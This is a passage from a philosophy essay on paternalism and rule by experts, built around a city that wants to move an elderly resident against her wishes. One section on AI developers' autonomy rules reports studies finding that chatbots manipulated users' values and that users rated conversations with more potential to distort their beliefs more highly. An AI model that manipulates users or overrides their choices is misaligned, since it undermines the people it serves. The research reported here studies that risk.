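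One of Mill's arguments is that even the most ordinary person knows her own feelings and circumstances far better than anyone else can, so society will probably get things wrong when it interferes in private life. Better data weaken this argument. The city already knows more than Edith about falls and survival, and if it had followed thousands of people through the same move, it might predict her mood in care housing better than she could. We are also assuming that the city has the right answer in her case.

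Mill also thought that choosing is part of a good life. People develop judgement and self-control by making choices, much as they develop muscles by using them, and a person's own way of arranging her life has value because it is hers. Better data don't affect this argument, because even if the city could predict exactly what Edith would choose after a month's thought and then did it for her, she still wouldn't have chosen it.

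A defender of the city can reply that the city has already counted the value of choosing, and that Edith would still be better off. If choosing is only one ingredient of welfare, enough of the others can outweigh it. The American philosopher Joel Feinberg avoided this problem in *Harm to Self* (1986) by comparing a competent adult's control over her life to a country's sovereignty over its territory. A country may not invade its neighbour just because it would govern it better. On this view, Edith's refusal is decisive however much she would gain. Mill couldn't easily say this, since he claimed to base his whole argument on utility, but Feinberg's view fits what most people believe about consent to surgery.

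### Soft and hard paternalism

*Soft paternalism* is interference with a choice that was uninformed or involuntary. *Hard paternalism* is interference with a choice that was informed and free.

| Case | Informed? | Free? | Kind of paternalism |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stopping a man who doesn't know that the bridge ahead is broken | No | Yes | Soft |
| Giving blood to a patient who has refused it and knows she may die | Yes | Usually | Usually hard |
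| Making drivers wear seat belts | Usually | Usually, though some just forget | Hard for some drivers, soft for others |
| Moving Edith | Yes | Yes | Hard |

Mill gives the example of a man about to cross an unsafe bridge. If there is no time to warn him, an officer may grab him, because "he does not desire to fall into the river." But if the bridge is only risky, Mill thought the officer should warn him and then let him cross, because only the man can judge whether his reason for crossing is worth the risk. Mill made exceptions for children and for people who are delirious or too distracted to think.

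Two court cases show why a refusal of blood can belong in either category. In 1979 Georgette Malette was taken unconscious to an Ontario hospital after a car crash. A nurse found a signed card in which she identified herself as a Jehovah's Witness and refused blood. A doctor gave her a transfusion anyway and may well have saved her life. She sued him, and in 1990 the province's Court of Appeal upheld an award of C$20,000. In the English case *Re T* (1992), a young woman who was not a Witness refused blood after spending time alone with her mother, who was one. Hospital staff had also reassured her that other treatments were available. The Court of Appeal held that doctors could lawfully give her blood, because she had been under her mother's influence and had not understood what she was refusing.

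Seat-belt laws are harder to classify because one rule covers everyone. According to the American road safety regulator, belts reduce a front-seat occupant's risk of dying in a crash by about 45%. A driver who forgets to buckle up would probably welcome the reminder. For a driver who knows the figures and hates the belt, the law is hard paternalism, though very mild. The law also has a non-paternalistic purpose, since an unbelted back-seat passenger can crush the person in front.

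Among the 1,000 residents, the city may find a man who refuses because he thinks care housing doesn't allow visitors. Correcting him is just giving information, and delaying his decision until he has seen the building would be soft paternalism at most, but neither would change Edith's mind.

### Conly's defence of coercion

The American philosopher Sarah Conly gives what may be the best defence of overriding informed adults in *Against Autonomy* (2013). Her argument goes roughly like this:

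1. People often choose in ways that defeat their own goals. For example, many smokers want a long and healthy life.
2. These mistakes come from biases that are common and predictable, and information often fails to correct them.
3. Stopping someone from making such a mistake helps her get what she wants.
4. So a government may forbid the choice if the ban works, does more good than harm, and is the most efficient way to prevent the mistake.

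Conly would ban cigarettes on these grounds. She thinks leaving people free to ruin their own plans is a strange way of respecting them. She also argues that a ban isn't insulting, because everyone has these weaknesses, including the officials who write the rules.

Her critics reply that people's goals differ. Some smokers know the odds and would rather have the cigarettes than the extra years, and a ban treats them like the smokers who want to quit. Conly can accept this, since almost every law is bad for somebody. Mario Rizzo and Glen Whitman object in *Escaping Paternalism* (2020) that officials have biases of their own and know little about each person's goals. Conly's answer is that officials can decide calmly and in advance, with the evidence in front of them. That is plausible for cigarettes, where the harm is large and well documented, but less plausible for a city that would save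 money on home visits by moving people out of their homes.

The philosopher Seana Shiffrin thinks paternalism is wrong because it involves putting one's own judgement in place of another person's on a matter that is hers to decide. Showing that everyone is biased doesn't answer this objection, because the decision could still be Edith's even if she is as biased as most people.

Conly's argument doesn't apply to Edith. Conly takes people's goals as given and corrects only their choice of means. Edith's goal is to go on living in her house, and refusing to move serves that goal. The argument would apply better to a neighbour who wants above all to see his great-grandchildren grow up, but keeps putting off the move because he hates packing. To move Edith, the city has to override her goals, which requires a stronger kind of paternalism than Conly defends.

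In *When Is It OK to Decide for Other People?*, the psychologist Dan Ariely (2026) is more comfortable with paternalism when a decision is big, hard to reverse and hard to learn from, and somebody else knows much more about it. He gives retirement saving as an example. Edith's decision seems to meet most of these conditions, since few people move into care often enough to get better at it. But the condition about reversibility favours leaving her at home, because she can still move next year if she stays, whereas she can't go back if the city moves her and someone else buys the house. Ariely also wants the result to be a standard for most people rather than "a prison", and suggests sensible defaults.

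### Nudges

A default is a kind of *nudge*, which Cass Sunstein and the economist Richard Thaler define as a change in how a choice is presented that predictably affects what people do, without forbidding any option or much changing the economic incentives. In 2001 Brigitte Madrian and Dennis Shea reported that after an American company began enrolling new employees in its pension plan unless they opted out, 86% participated, compared with about half of those hired shortly before the change. The city could similarly reserve a place in care housing for each resident and send a simple form for declining it. Edith would return the form, so the city would not have overridden her.

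Thaler and Sunstein say that a nudge should make people better off "as judged by themselves". They intend this to stop planners from imposing their own idea of a good life, but it leaves open when the person judges. Suppose a resident with no strong opinion is moved because he never returned the form to opt out, and six months later he is glad he moved. If he had stayed, he would have been glad of that too. Sunstein acknowledged in 2018 that the standard doesn't give a single answer in such cases.

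### Looking for a person's true preferences

Economists have tried to avoid this difficulty by working out what a person would choose if she made no errors. Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel published an especially careful version in 2009. They begin with all the choices a person makes, including choices between the same options in different *frames*. A frame is a feature of the situation, such as which option comes first, that may affect her choice but that the planner considers irrelevant to how good the options are. Their basic rule is:

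*x* is better than *y* for her if she never chooses *y* when *x* is available, whatever the frame.

If she chooses *x* in one frame and *y* in another, the rule gives no verdict. The planner may then discard any choice she made because of a demonstrable mistake, such as misreading the options, and apply the rule to the rest. Bernheim and Rangel present this as a way of using choices to assess welfare and do not claim to have found hidden preferences, but other economists describe such corrections as revealing what people truly want.

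Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden (2016) call this approach *preference purification*. They argue that it treats a human being as a rational agent with consistent preferences, trapped inside a psychological shell that distorts them. The economist's job is to work out what the inner agent prefers. But psychologists explain choices by processes such as attention, memory and mood, and their research gives no evidence of an inner agent whose preferences don't depend on these. In one of the paper's examples, a man in a cafeteria takes cake when the cake is at the front and fruit when the fruit is. He knows what both are and reasons correctly. If the display affects how much he feels like having cake, correcting errors won't reveal which he really prefers.

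Even when a person seems to have made an error, there may be two ways to correct it. Suppose another resident, Frank, agrees in January to move in June, then refuses when the van arrives. Two well-known biases could explain this. People often give too much weight to the present, and they tend to underestimate how strongly they will feel about something far off. In the table, Frank says yes when his total is above zero.

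| | Today counts for too much | Distant feelings seem too weak |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Real gain from life in care housing | 10 | 10 |
| Real loss from leaving home | 8 | 11 |
| Error | He counts anything in the future at 70% | In January he expects a loss of only 8 |
| January | 0.7 × 10 − 0.7 × 8 = +1.4, so yes | 10 − 8 = +2, so yes |
| June | 0.7 × 10 − 8 = −1, so no | 10 − 11 = −1, so no |
| Without the error | 10 − 8 = +2, so he should move | 10 − 11 = −1, so he should stay |

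Both explanations fit everything Frank did, but one implies that he truly prefers to move and the other that he truly prefers to stay. The city could look for more evidence, such as whether he also puts off other chores, or whether he was surprised by how much he missed his car after selling it. But he may well have both biases, and then his true preference depends on exactly how strong each one is. An official who already wants Frank in care housing can easily settle on the explanation that supports moving him.

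### Overrides that most people accept

Almost everyone accepts some paternalism. Parents make children go to school and hold them still for vaccinations. In an emergency, doctors operate on an unconscious patient without consent, but they need his consent for further treatment once he wakes up.

Adults who can't make a decision for themselves are a harder case, because someone has to judge whether they can. In England and Wales, the Mental Capacity Act 2005 requires people to presume that an adult has capacity. She lacks it for a particular decision if, because of an impairment of the mind or brain, she can't understand the relevant information, remember it for long enough, use or weigh it, or communicate her choice. An unwise decision alone doesn't show that she lacks capacity. If she lacks it, whoever decides for her must consider her wishes, feelings and values, and whether a less restrictive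 option would work.

Judges had upheld refusals of treatment by very ill people before the Act. In 1993 a man with paranoid schizophrenia at Broadmoor, a secure hospital, refused to let surgeons amputate his gangrenous foot. A surgeon had put his chance of surviving without the operation at 15%. The High Court found that he understood the choice despite his delusions, and he survived with less drastic treatment.

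An assessor could use the words "use or weigh" to treat unusual values as a disability. In 2015 a London hospital asked the Court of Protection for permission to give dialysis to a woman who had damaged her kidneys in a suicide attempt. She would probably have recovered with treatment, but she refused it because she did not want to grow old and felt that her life had lost its "sparkle". The hospital argued that she couldn't weigh her good prognosis. The judge held that she had capacity, because a person who understands a fact may be able to weigh it and still give it no weight in her decision. Edith treats the 1.5 years in much the same way.

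People can also arrange in advance for others to override them. Ulysses ordered his sailors to tie him to the mast and to ignore him when he begged for release. Some people with bipolar disorder likewise want to ask doctors to treat them during a future manic episode even if they object at the time. Tania Gergel and colleagues (2021) analysed survey answers from 565 people with the condition in the UK and found that 82% endorsed the idea. Many said their thinking when ill was so different that they didn't regard it as their own.

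Dementia makes such instructions more controversial. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin discussed Margo, a woman with Alzheimer's disease who seemed very happy, spending her days with peanut butter sandwiches and a book she never really read. Dworkin thought that if she had signed an instruction years earlier refusing life-saving treatment in the event of dementia, doctors should follow it, out of respect for the woman who had shaped her life by her own values. The bioethicist Rebecca Dresser objected that this would sacrifice a contented patient to concerns she no longer has. Unlike a person who recovers from mania, Margo could never say afterwards whether she was glad that her doctors had held her to her plan.

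Superior knowledge doesn't explain why these overrides are acceptable, since dentists also know more than their patients and still need consent. In 1990 an English court let doctors give blood to a 15-year-old Jehovah's Witness with leukaemia, whom the judge considered intelligent. After he turned 18 he refused further transfusions and died. His doctors presumably knew more about leukaemia than he did both when the court overruled him and when he was allowed to refuse.

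In the accepted cases, the reason for interfering doesn't depend on the choice being a bad one. The person is a child, is unconscious, can't follow the information, or has authorised the interference herself. People can usually establish this without first deciding what is good for her. Except with young children, whoever decides for the patient is also supposed to be guided by what the patient values or used to value. None of these reasons applies to Edith. If she later develops dementia, the city may have to decide for her, but her long-held wish to stay at home would still count in favour of keeping her there.

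### What AI developers tell their models to do

Developers of AI systems face a small version of the city's problem when a user asks for something that seems bad for the user. OpenAI publishes a document, the Model Spec, that sets out how its models should behave. In the *Model Spec* (2025), OpenAI aimed to maximise users' autonomy wherever that was safe and feasible. In October 2026 it reorganised the document around five values. One is human agency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

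In a passage of the new text that the blogger thezvi quotes at length in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, OpenAI warns against a model that privately decides what someone "really" wants. If a user is about to send an angry email, the model can point out that he might regret it, but it must not treat its prediction of what he would decide on reflection as "a decision the user has already made". Railton's theory, on which a person's good depends on what she would want with full information, might lead a model to do this.

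OpenAI applies the same idea when a model acts on someone's behalf. Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* describes a model booking a business trip to London on a $4,000 budget. The model must not exceed the budget, even if doing so would serve the user's interests.

In another of OpenAI's examples, a user gives the model an advance instruction to stop him from ordering sweets on impulse, then asks for a chocolate lava cake. The model should ask him one question and place the order if he confirms. Clubic reports that it shouldn't ask at all if he wants cupcakes for his child's class. thezvi objects that people should be able to bind themselves more firmly than this. That seems right for someone who asks for it with a clear head, but a firmer rule would sometimes hold him to a plan he has good reason to change, because a model can't easily tell a craving from a change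 of mind.

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which Anthropic published in January 2026 for its Claude models, takes a similar position. It says Claude should respect a user's right to make decisions "within their own life and purview". If a programmer wants a bug fixed in a way that Claude thinks is a mistake, Claude can say so but should still try to fix it the programmer's way. Claude should also care about users' long-term flourishing "without being paternalistic". The document describes users as intelligent adults who can determine what is good for them, which resembles Mill's argument from knowledge. As models come to know more, users' right to decide may become a more important reason to defer to them than their knowledge of their own good.

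These documents describe what the companies want. According to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*, OpenAI says its current models don't yet fully follow the new version, and Anthropic's *Claude’s new constitution* includes a similar warning about Claude. In *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), Benjamin Sturgeon and colleagues tested how well chatbots supported people's agency, using AI models to write the test messages and grade the replies. They found low to moderate support overall, though the models they tested are now old. Anthropic's models did best on average but worst at avoiding manipulation of the user's values.

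Mrinank Sharma and colleagues examined 1.5 million real conversations with Claude in *Who's in Charge?* (2026). They looked for exchanges that could distort a person's beliefs or values, or lead her to act against her values, for instance by sending a partner a message the model had written word for word. Fewer than one conversation in a thousand had severe potential for this, but users gave higher ratings to conversations with greater potential. A developer who trained a model on such ratings could therefore weaken people's control over their lives with their approval, which is also a problem for the standard "as judged by themselves".

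The developers' rules about autonomy mainly protect the person giving the instructions. If a city official asked a model to plan the relocation, the official would be the user and Edith would be a third party. Askell and colleagues want Claude to give weight to third parties' interests, but giving weight to Edith's interests does not require treating her refusal as final. The city could claim to be serving her interests, since by assumption she would be better off in care housing.

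## Why knowing better may not give a right to rule

A well-informed neighbour could also care about Edith's interests, but nobody thinks he has the right to have her moved. A city is different because it has to make rules for people who disagree. It sets taxes, closes roads and decides how much home care to fund, and each decision binds thousands of people who would have chosen something else. If some people have to decide for others, it seems sensible to leave the decisions to whoever makes them best.

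Plato drew this conclusion in the *Republic*, where philosophers rule. A common analogy is with medicine, since a patient with a dangerous illness would be foolish to let passers-by vote on the treatment. The American philosopher David Estlund, who introduced the word "epistocracy" for rule by those who know best, has analysed the argument for it. It goes roughly like this:

1. Some answers to political questions are better than others.
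2. Some people know the better answers more often than other people do.
3. If some people know better, they should have authority over those who know less.
4. So those who know better should rule.

Premise 3 is the city's step 5 applied to a whole government. Estlund had human experts in mind, but John Danaher has since extended the argument to algorithms.

Many democrats attack premise 1 or premise 2, but Estlund accepts both. He uses "truth" in politics in a minimal sense, so if sex discrimination is unjust, it is true that it is unjust. Anyone who complains that other voters are badly misinformed already seems to accept premise 2.

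### The expert/boss fallacy

Estlund rejects premise 3. In a 2006 debate with the economist Bryan Caplan, he called the inference from "I know best" to "I should rule" the *expert/boss fallacy*, and answered it by asking, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?"

Estlund's overview of his theory, *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority* (2009), returns to the medical analogy. A doctor, like a dentist, gets her right to operate mainly from the patient's consent. Most citizens have never consented to their government, so its authority needs some other basis, and expertise alone doesn't supply one.

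Estlund uses religion to test whether knowledge is enough for a right to rule. If it were, and the Catholic Church were right about God and about which laws God wants, Catholics would have a right to rule everyone else, including atheists who see no reason to believe them. Hardly anyone accepts that, and Estlund thinks the argument is no better when it is made for economists instead of Catholics.

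To explain what is missing, he proposes the *qualified acceptability requirement*, under which nobody has legitimate power over another person without a justification that every qualified point of view could accept. Crazy or vicious points of view don't qualify, so a racist can't defeat the case for equal rights by objecting to it. But a mistaken point of view can qualify, so an atheist's doubts about Catholic doctrine would count even if the doctrine were true.

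Suppose five economists really know best how a country should tax its citizens. Their knowledge can justify their rule only if the claim that they have it is acceptable from every qualified point of view. A sane and decent citizen could doubt that claim, perhaps because she thinks economists care too little about fairness. Even if she is wrong about these five, their knowledge can't justify their power over her as long as her doubt is reasonable.

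### Extra votes for the educated

Estlund thinks the hardest case for his view comes from John Stuart Mill. Mill wanted nearly every adult to have a vote, but educated people to have more than one. Unlike "the wise", educated people are easy to identify, and it would be odd to deny that education helps people govern well.

In *Why Not Epistocracy* (2003), Estlund argues that the educated part of a population may not govern more wisely than the whole, though he grants that the population would govern itself more wisely if it were better educated. Educated people may differ from others in ways that outweigh the benefits of their education. If racists were especially keen to go to university, for example, giving graduates extra votes could make the laws worse. Estlund calls this the *demographic objection*, and thinks it is among the best reasons for rejecting the literacy tests that once kept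 many Black citizens in the American South from voting. According to Landa and Pevnick (2019), most democratic theorists reject epistocracy because of this objection and because people reasonably disagree about who knows best.

A statistician could try to answer the demographic objection by giving extra votes only to a sample of graduates that matches the population in race, class and sex. Caplan made a similar correction when he compared the economic beliefs of American economists with those of the public. In the debate collected in Cato Unbound's *About this Issue*, he replied that the two groups still disagree when he controls for race, gender, income and job security, and that economists disagree with rich white men almost as often as with everyone else.

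Estlund answered that researchers know from past experience to control for these factors, and that there may be others nobody has thought of. In the 2003 essay, he imagines that highly educated people turn out to be more sexually frustrated and govern as irrational puritans.

The problem with this answer is that no amount of evidence could establish a group's claim to know better if citizens can reject it because of a flaw that nobody can name or test for. Estlund says that a worry doesn't qualify merely because nobody can refute it, but he considers this one reasonable given the history of governments that privileged some citizens over others. His view seems right when a group wants power over everything, but less convincing when the group wants to do one narrow job and outsiders can check its results, as they can with flood forecasts.

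Estlund also has to explain why democracy passes his test. He doesn't think fairness is enough, because tossing a coin between two policies would be as fair as a vote and much cheaper. He compares democracy to trial by jury. If a court convicts a man after a proper trial, a jailer shouldn't release him even if she thinks he is innocent. The verdict binds her even if it is mistaken, partly because trials are fairly good at separating the guilty from the innocent. Estlund thinks democratic laws bind people in a similar way. He argues that public discussion and voting do better than chance, and better than any other procedure acceptable to all qualified points of view. A panel of experts might do better still, but it wouldn't be acceptable to all of them.

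### Caplan's two objections

Caplan suspected this defence of democracy was circular. He considers the average American's economic views at least moderately crazy, so by Estlund's own standard those views shouldn't count. If Estlund counts them because they are popular, he seems to assume the democratic conclusion he wants to prove.

Estlund replied that his requirement depends on whether a reasonable person could object, not on popularity, and that one reasonable objection counts for more than a million unreasonable ones. The requirement also does not guarantee a result in favor of democracy. He said that if nobody could reasonably doubt the economists' superior political wisdom, that wisdom would justify their rule, within limits.

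This answers the charge of circularity, but Caplan also asked how wrong a majority can be before it becomes too unreasonable to rule. Estlund said only that majorities may not do certain things, such as boil someone in oil, and that the exact limits are hard to state. More than a decade later, Estlund (2019), in *Epistocratic Paternalism*, considered such a case, in which voters would choose to end democracy itself. In the works discussed here, he doesn't say exactly which points of view qualify, so two people could apply his requirement to the same panel of economists and reach opposite conclusions.

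Caplan's other objection is that majorities also give people orders. When voters impose a tariff, they make all consumers, including those who voted against it, pay more for imports. Caplan (2006) points out in *The Bossy Majority* that economists who struck down the tariff would mostly be stopping some people from bossing others. He also thinks that if it is arrogant to give orders because one knows better, it is even more arrogant to give them without knowing better.

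In *On Bosses*, Estlund agrees that a majority gives orders just as a panel would. He doesn't object to bosses as such. He thinks some may be able to justify their authority, but not by claiming to know best.

Caplan is right that an order is still an order to the people who were outvoted. But his objection supports Edith rather than the city. He said in the same debate that if he were advising someone about her own life, he would respect her refusal even if he knew for sure what was best for her. He wants to overrule majorities because their mistakes harm other people. Edith's refusal doesn't force anyone else to stay at home. The city might object that visiting her costs taxpayers money, but that argument would be about the budget and wouldn't depend on knowing what is good for her.

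### A claim to competent government

The American philosopher Jason Brennan defends a form of epistocracy without using premise 3. In *The Right to a Competent Electorate* (2011), he imagines three juries. The first ignores the trial, the second bases its verdict on conspiracy theories, and the third convicts a man because he is a Muslim. It would be wrong to enforce their verdicts, even if one happened to be correct.

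Brennan explains this with the *competence principle*. Under this principle, it is unjust to forcibly take people's life, liberty or property, or significantly alter their prospects, through incompetent decisions or decisions made by incompetent or morally unreasonable people. Voters choose the governments whose decisions have these effects. Brennan therefore argues that if defendants have a right to a competent jury, citizens have a right to a competent electorate. He suggests letting people vote only if they pass an exam on basic social science and the candidates.

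He relies on an *anti-authority tenet*, which says that people's ignorance or unreasonableness about politics justifies not giving them authority over others. He doesn't claim that experts should be in charge, just as someone who wants to keep drunk drivers off the road isn't claiming that sober people may take their cars.

Brennan accepts, for the sake of argument, that a voter exam would violate Estlund's requirement, because reasonable people would disagree about the pass mark. But democracies already deny children the vote on grounds of competence, even though some 17-year-olds know more about politics than many adults. Brennan prefers the exam as the lesser injustice, because he considers a good one about as unjust as a voting age, and universal suffrage about as unjust as enforcing the verdicts of bad juries. Estlund had admitted in a footnote to his 2003 essay that excluding children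 raises an important challenge to his argument.

Still, a voting age has two advantages over an exam. Every child who grows up gets the vote, and an age limit is harder for a governing party to rig than an exam, where it could choose questions that its opponents' supporters tend to get wrong. Brennan acknowledges this danger, admits that nobody knows how well exams would work, and suggests trying one in a single American state first.

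Brennan's critics doubt that his system would improve government. *Democratic Legitimacy and the Competence Objection* (2019) argues that it would probably produce worse decisions. María Pía Méndez gives one possible reason, which *On Epistocracy's Epistemic Problem* (Gibbons 2022) summarises before replying to it. She argues that well-informed voters who resemble one another would lack reliable information about what less informed citizens want. *Democratic Legitimacy and the Competence Obligation* argues that restricting the vote can't guarantee a competent decision, and that political parties should make voters' task easier by being politically sound themselves.

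The jury analogy also has a weakness. A court can question twelve jurors about one case and watch them throughout the trial. A government that screened millions of voters could test their general knowledge, but it would learn little about how each voter had decided.

Even if Brennan is right about voting, his argument gives the city no reason to move Edith, because he holds that people have a basic right to decide for themselves but not for others. His principle also restricts officials, and would have ruled out Robodebt's averaging of incomes, for instance.

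### Rule by expert institutions

*Estlund on Epistocracy* (Lippert-Rasmussen, 2012) argues that Estlund's requirement does not block every argument for epistocracy, and that Estlund overlooks some plausible versions of it. A group might claim narrower knowledge than "what is best for the country". A reasonable citizen can doubt that toxicologists know what makes a good society, but she can hardly doubt that they know better than she does how much arsenic in drinking water is dangerous. Other epistocrats would keep everyone involved, as in Mulligan's *Plural Voting for the Twenty-first Century*, which proposes giving as many people as possible a vote and weighting the votes by competence.

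Lippert-Rasmussen still denies that greater expertise always warrants authority, but for a different reason. The way people make a decision can affect which options they have. Suppose we score policies from 0 to 10. Experts who rule alone can choose among policies worth 4, 5 and 6, and they correctly choose the 6. If the public decides, people cooperate more, so policies worth 5, 7 and 9 become possible. The public misses the best one and chooses the 7, but still does better than the experts. Similarly, if the city asks Edith what would help her, a neighbour might offer to look in every morning, an option that may not exist if the city just sends a van.

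In *Limited Epistocracy and Political Inclusion*, the philosopher Anne Jeffrey defends a *limited epistocracy*, in which expert institutions rule only within their own fields. Their experts would know things that ordinary citizens and politicians couldn't work out for themselves, and the institutions could issue binding orders without an elected official's approval. One of her examples is the response to Hurricane Katrina, which people criticised as slow, partly because they thought officials had delayed declaring an emergency. She suggests merging the National Weather Service with the federal disaster agency, so that the agency's powers would take effect as soon as the forecasters identified an emergency.

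She argues that such an institution can be legitimate because it interferes with people only for good reasons that don't conflict with anyone's reasonable convictions. It also avoids endless disputes about who is a political expert, since fields such as medicine and climate science have their own standards, which most outsiders trust.

According to Brennan, Estlund agrees that handing the right issues to the right experts would lead to better and more just decisions. But Estlund thinks it is difficult to know which experts to trust with which issues, and to justify that choice publicly.

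In the hurricane case, forecasters may know that a flood has a 10% chance of reaching a town. But deciding whether to order 50,000 people to leave involves inductive risk, and meteorologists have no special knowledge of how bad a needless evacuation would be compared with a failure to evacuate. Thomas Christiano, an American philosopher of democracy, has described a division of labour in which citizens choose a society's aims and experts choose the means. Under this arrangement, citizens or their representatives could decide in advance what level of risk justifies an evacuation. Forecasters could then order one without waiting for a politician, but they would be applying a value judgement that citizens or their representatives had already made.

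Anne Jeffrey worries more about *political inclusion*. If citizens ought to both believe and obey the experts, they seem to have no rational way to object. During Liberia's 2014 Ebola epidemic, many people preferred traditional healing and burial practices that helped to spread the disease. On her account, the government could dismiss their objections as unreasonable because the medical evidence was against them, even though the practices expressed religious and cultural values.

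Her remedy is for expert institutions to issue only directives that leave people several workable options. Under this rule, the city could still override Edith by letting her choose only among three care homes, but it wouldn't be overriding her if she could also choose to stay in her house with a visiting nurse.

### Raz's service conception

Even if knowing better doesn't entitle anyone to rule, it is often sensible to do what knowledgeable people say. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz based a theory of authority on this idea, the *service conception*, which he revised and defended in an article, Raz (2006), in *The Problem of Authority*. On this theory, a directive binds a person if it meets two conditions:

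- **Better conformity:** by following the directive, she would act more closely in line with reasons that already apply to her than she would by relying on her own judgement.
- **Independence:** on this matter, acting on the right reasons is more important than deciding for herself.

When both conditions hold, the directive replaces her own weighing of the reasons. If she weighed them all again and obeyed only when she agreed, she would repeat the mistakes the directive was supposed to prevent.

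| Directive | Would following it help her act on reasons she already has? | Is it more important that she decides for herself? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Take 5 mg of a blood thinner each day | Yes, if she wants to prevent a stroke and the doctor knows the safe dose | No, although she may refuse the drug altogether |
| Pay 20% of her income in tax | Usually, because she ought to pay a fair share and can't work out a common rate alone | No, because a tax system would fail if everyone chose their own rate |
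| Move to care housing | In Edith's case yes, by assumption | Plausibly yes |

The medicine case is the easiest. Few people care about choosing the number of milligrams themselves, and a wrong guess could kill them.

The tax case is less clear, because people disagree about what a fair share is. But a taxpayer who thinks 18% would be fairer may still have good reason to pay 20%, since hospitals and roads depend on millions of people following the same rule. If the government demanded 95% to build a palace, obeying would no longer help her do what she already ought to do, so the demand wouldn't bind her.

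Raz accepts that authority can vary from person to person. A pharmacologist who understands a drug better than officials do might have no duty to follow their rule about it, while her neighbour has one. Governments usually claim the same authority over everyone, so on Raz's view they often claim more than they have.

In the relocation case, the city might argue that an extra year and a half of life matters more than letting Edith decide. Raz's second condition requires this comparison but doesn't explain how to make it. Still, where to live at the end of one's life is as personal a choice as whom to marry. If deciding for oneself doesn't take priority here, it is hard to think of a case where it would. The condition is a much weaker objection to relocating a resident with severe dementia, who can no longer make the decision.

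The service conception also concerns what people have a duty to do, which is different from what others may force them to do. Even if Edith had a duty to follow the city's directive, the city would still have to show that it is permitted to carry her out of the house.

### Finding the expert

Raz's first condition is harder to meet than it looks, because a person can't benefit from following an expert unless she can tell who the expert is. In *Authority and Expertise*, Viehoff (2016) uses this point to reject rule by experts without relying on Estlund's requirement.

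Suppose that people get a certain kind of question right 70% of the time. A true expert gets it right 90% of the time, and an impostor who looks just as convincing gets it right 50% of the time. If people could always recognise the expert, they would gain 20 points by deferring to her. But suppose they choose the true expert only 60% of the time and the impostor otherwise. Their accuracy is then:

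0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 50% = 54% + 20% = 74%

They gain only four points. These figures are invented, but they show how much depends on recognising the expert:

| How often people choose the true expert | Accuracy if they defer | Change from 70% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 90% | +20 points |
| 80% | 82% | +12 points |
| 60% | 74% | +4 points |
| 50% | 70% | None |
| 40% | 66% | −4 points |

Experts are easier to identify in some subjects than in others. A customer who can't make shoes can tell whether a pair fits, and patients can compare surgeons by how many of their patients survive. But a person can check someone else's moral judgement only against her own considered moral judgement. If hers is unreliable, her choice of moral expert may be unreliable too.

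Viehoff argues that political authority depends partly on moral expertise because governments do more than advise people on how to reach their goals. A law requiring parents to send their children to school, for example, applies whatever the parents want. Whoever makes such laws has to weigh competing considerations to decide what people must do.

Political authority also requires most people to have a duty to obey the same ruler. Even if every citizen in a morally diverse society found someone whose moral judgement was better than her own, a socialist and a conservative would probably find different people, so no single expert would have authority over both.

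Viehoff considers whether people could agree on a ruler without understanding why they should obey. Young children benefit from obeying their parents even though they know nothing about expertise. Similarly, citizens might obey anyone who held a certain title, and this would help them as long as only experts held it. But power and money would attract people who wanted the title without the expertise. Citizens who didn't know that the title was meant to indicate expertise couldn't tell when it no longer did.

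The political theorist Jeffrey Friedman raised a related problem in the 2006 debate. A degree shows that a person has learned what her teachers believe, but those beliefs may not be true. He doubted that Caplan would be so keen on rule by economists if those economists had trained in the Soviet Union.

Viehoff's objection has an advantage over Estlund's because it doesn't need a line between qualified and unqualified points of view. But it depends on how well people can recognise expertise, so it has less force on technical questions, where expertise is easier to recognise. If the city has a good record of forecasting survival, residents may have reason to believe its next forecast, but not to accept how it ranks a home against years of life. Placani (2021) goes further and doubts that people can know who has authority over them in the way Raz's theory requires.

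Expertise can still matter in government. Viehoff thinks voters may prefer competent candidates, and the rules for filling an office may take competence into account. A country can require its judges to have studied law, for example. Legal knowledge is then a reason to make someone a judge, but her authority comes from the office, so a brilliant lawyer who has never been a judge can't sentence anyone.

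### Equality apart from results

Some philosophers think that rule by experts would be wrong even if everyone could recognise the experts and they governed better than voters. Christiano argues in *The Constitution of Equality* (2008) that a just society treats its members' interests as equally important in a way they can see for themselves. People disagree about what justice requires, and everyone tends to understand their own kind of life best. If the law gives some citizens less say for supposedly poor judgement, they can reasonably fear that it will neglect their interests, and they can see that it doesn't treat them as equals.

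In *Rule Over None* (2014), Niko Kolodny focuses on how citizens stand towards one another. A servant with a kind and sensible master may live well, but he is still his master's inferior. Kolodny thinks citizens avoid this relationship when they have an equal opportunity to influence the decisions that bind them. Even if a ruling class of experts made good decisions, the inequality would remain.

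These arguments give all the residents a complaint against rule by the city's experts, but they don't fully protect Edith from the other citizens. If every adult in the city voted and four in five chose to move her, she would have an equal say and still lose her home. She also needs a right that limits what a majority may do to her. Christiano accepts that democratic authority has such limits.

*Instrumentalists*, such as the American philosopher Richard Arneson, reply that political power is only as good as its results. A vote is a small amount of power over other people, and Arneson denies that anyone has a basic right to such power. If an unequal system would reliably save thousands of lives a year, an instrumentalist would ask how equal votes could be worth so many deaths. Existing democracies also distribute power unequally. Judges and ministers have far more than other citizens, and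 Estlund points out that a voter in Rhode Island has more influence on the make-up of Congress than one in New York. Partly for this reason, he isn't sure that equal voting power is the right ideal.

Kolodny can answer that judges and ministers are ultimately accountable to citizens who have equal votes. That explains why their power is less objectionable than a master's, but it doesn't show how much equality matters when preserving it means that more people die. Someone who thinks both equality and results matter has to weigh them against each other.

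An instrumentalist can also support democracy, because rulers who don't face elections may stop serving the people they rule. Brennan, who would take the vote away from incompetent citizens, concedes that the best governments today are all democracies with universal adult suffrage.

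## Whether an algorithm can hold legitimate authority

Some objections to rule by experts seem weaker when the expert is a computer system. Software belongs to no social class and has no use for money or status, and auditors can test it on a million cases before anyone relies on it. But inferring that the system should rule because it knows best would still be the expert/boss fallacy. Some philosophers think rule by algorithm also has its own problem because the people living under it may be unable to understand it.

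### Danaher's threat of algocracy

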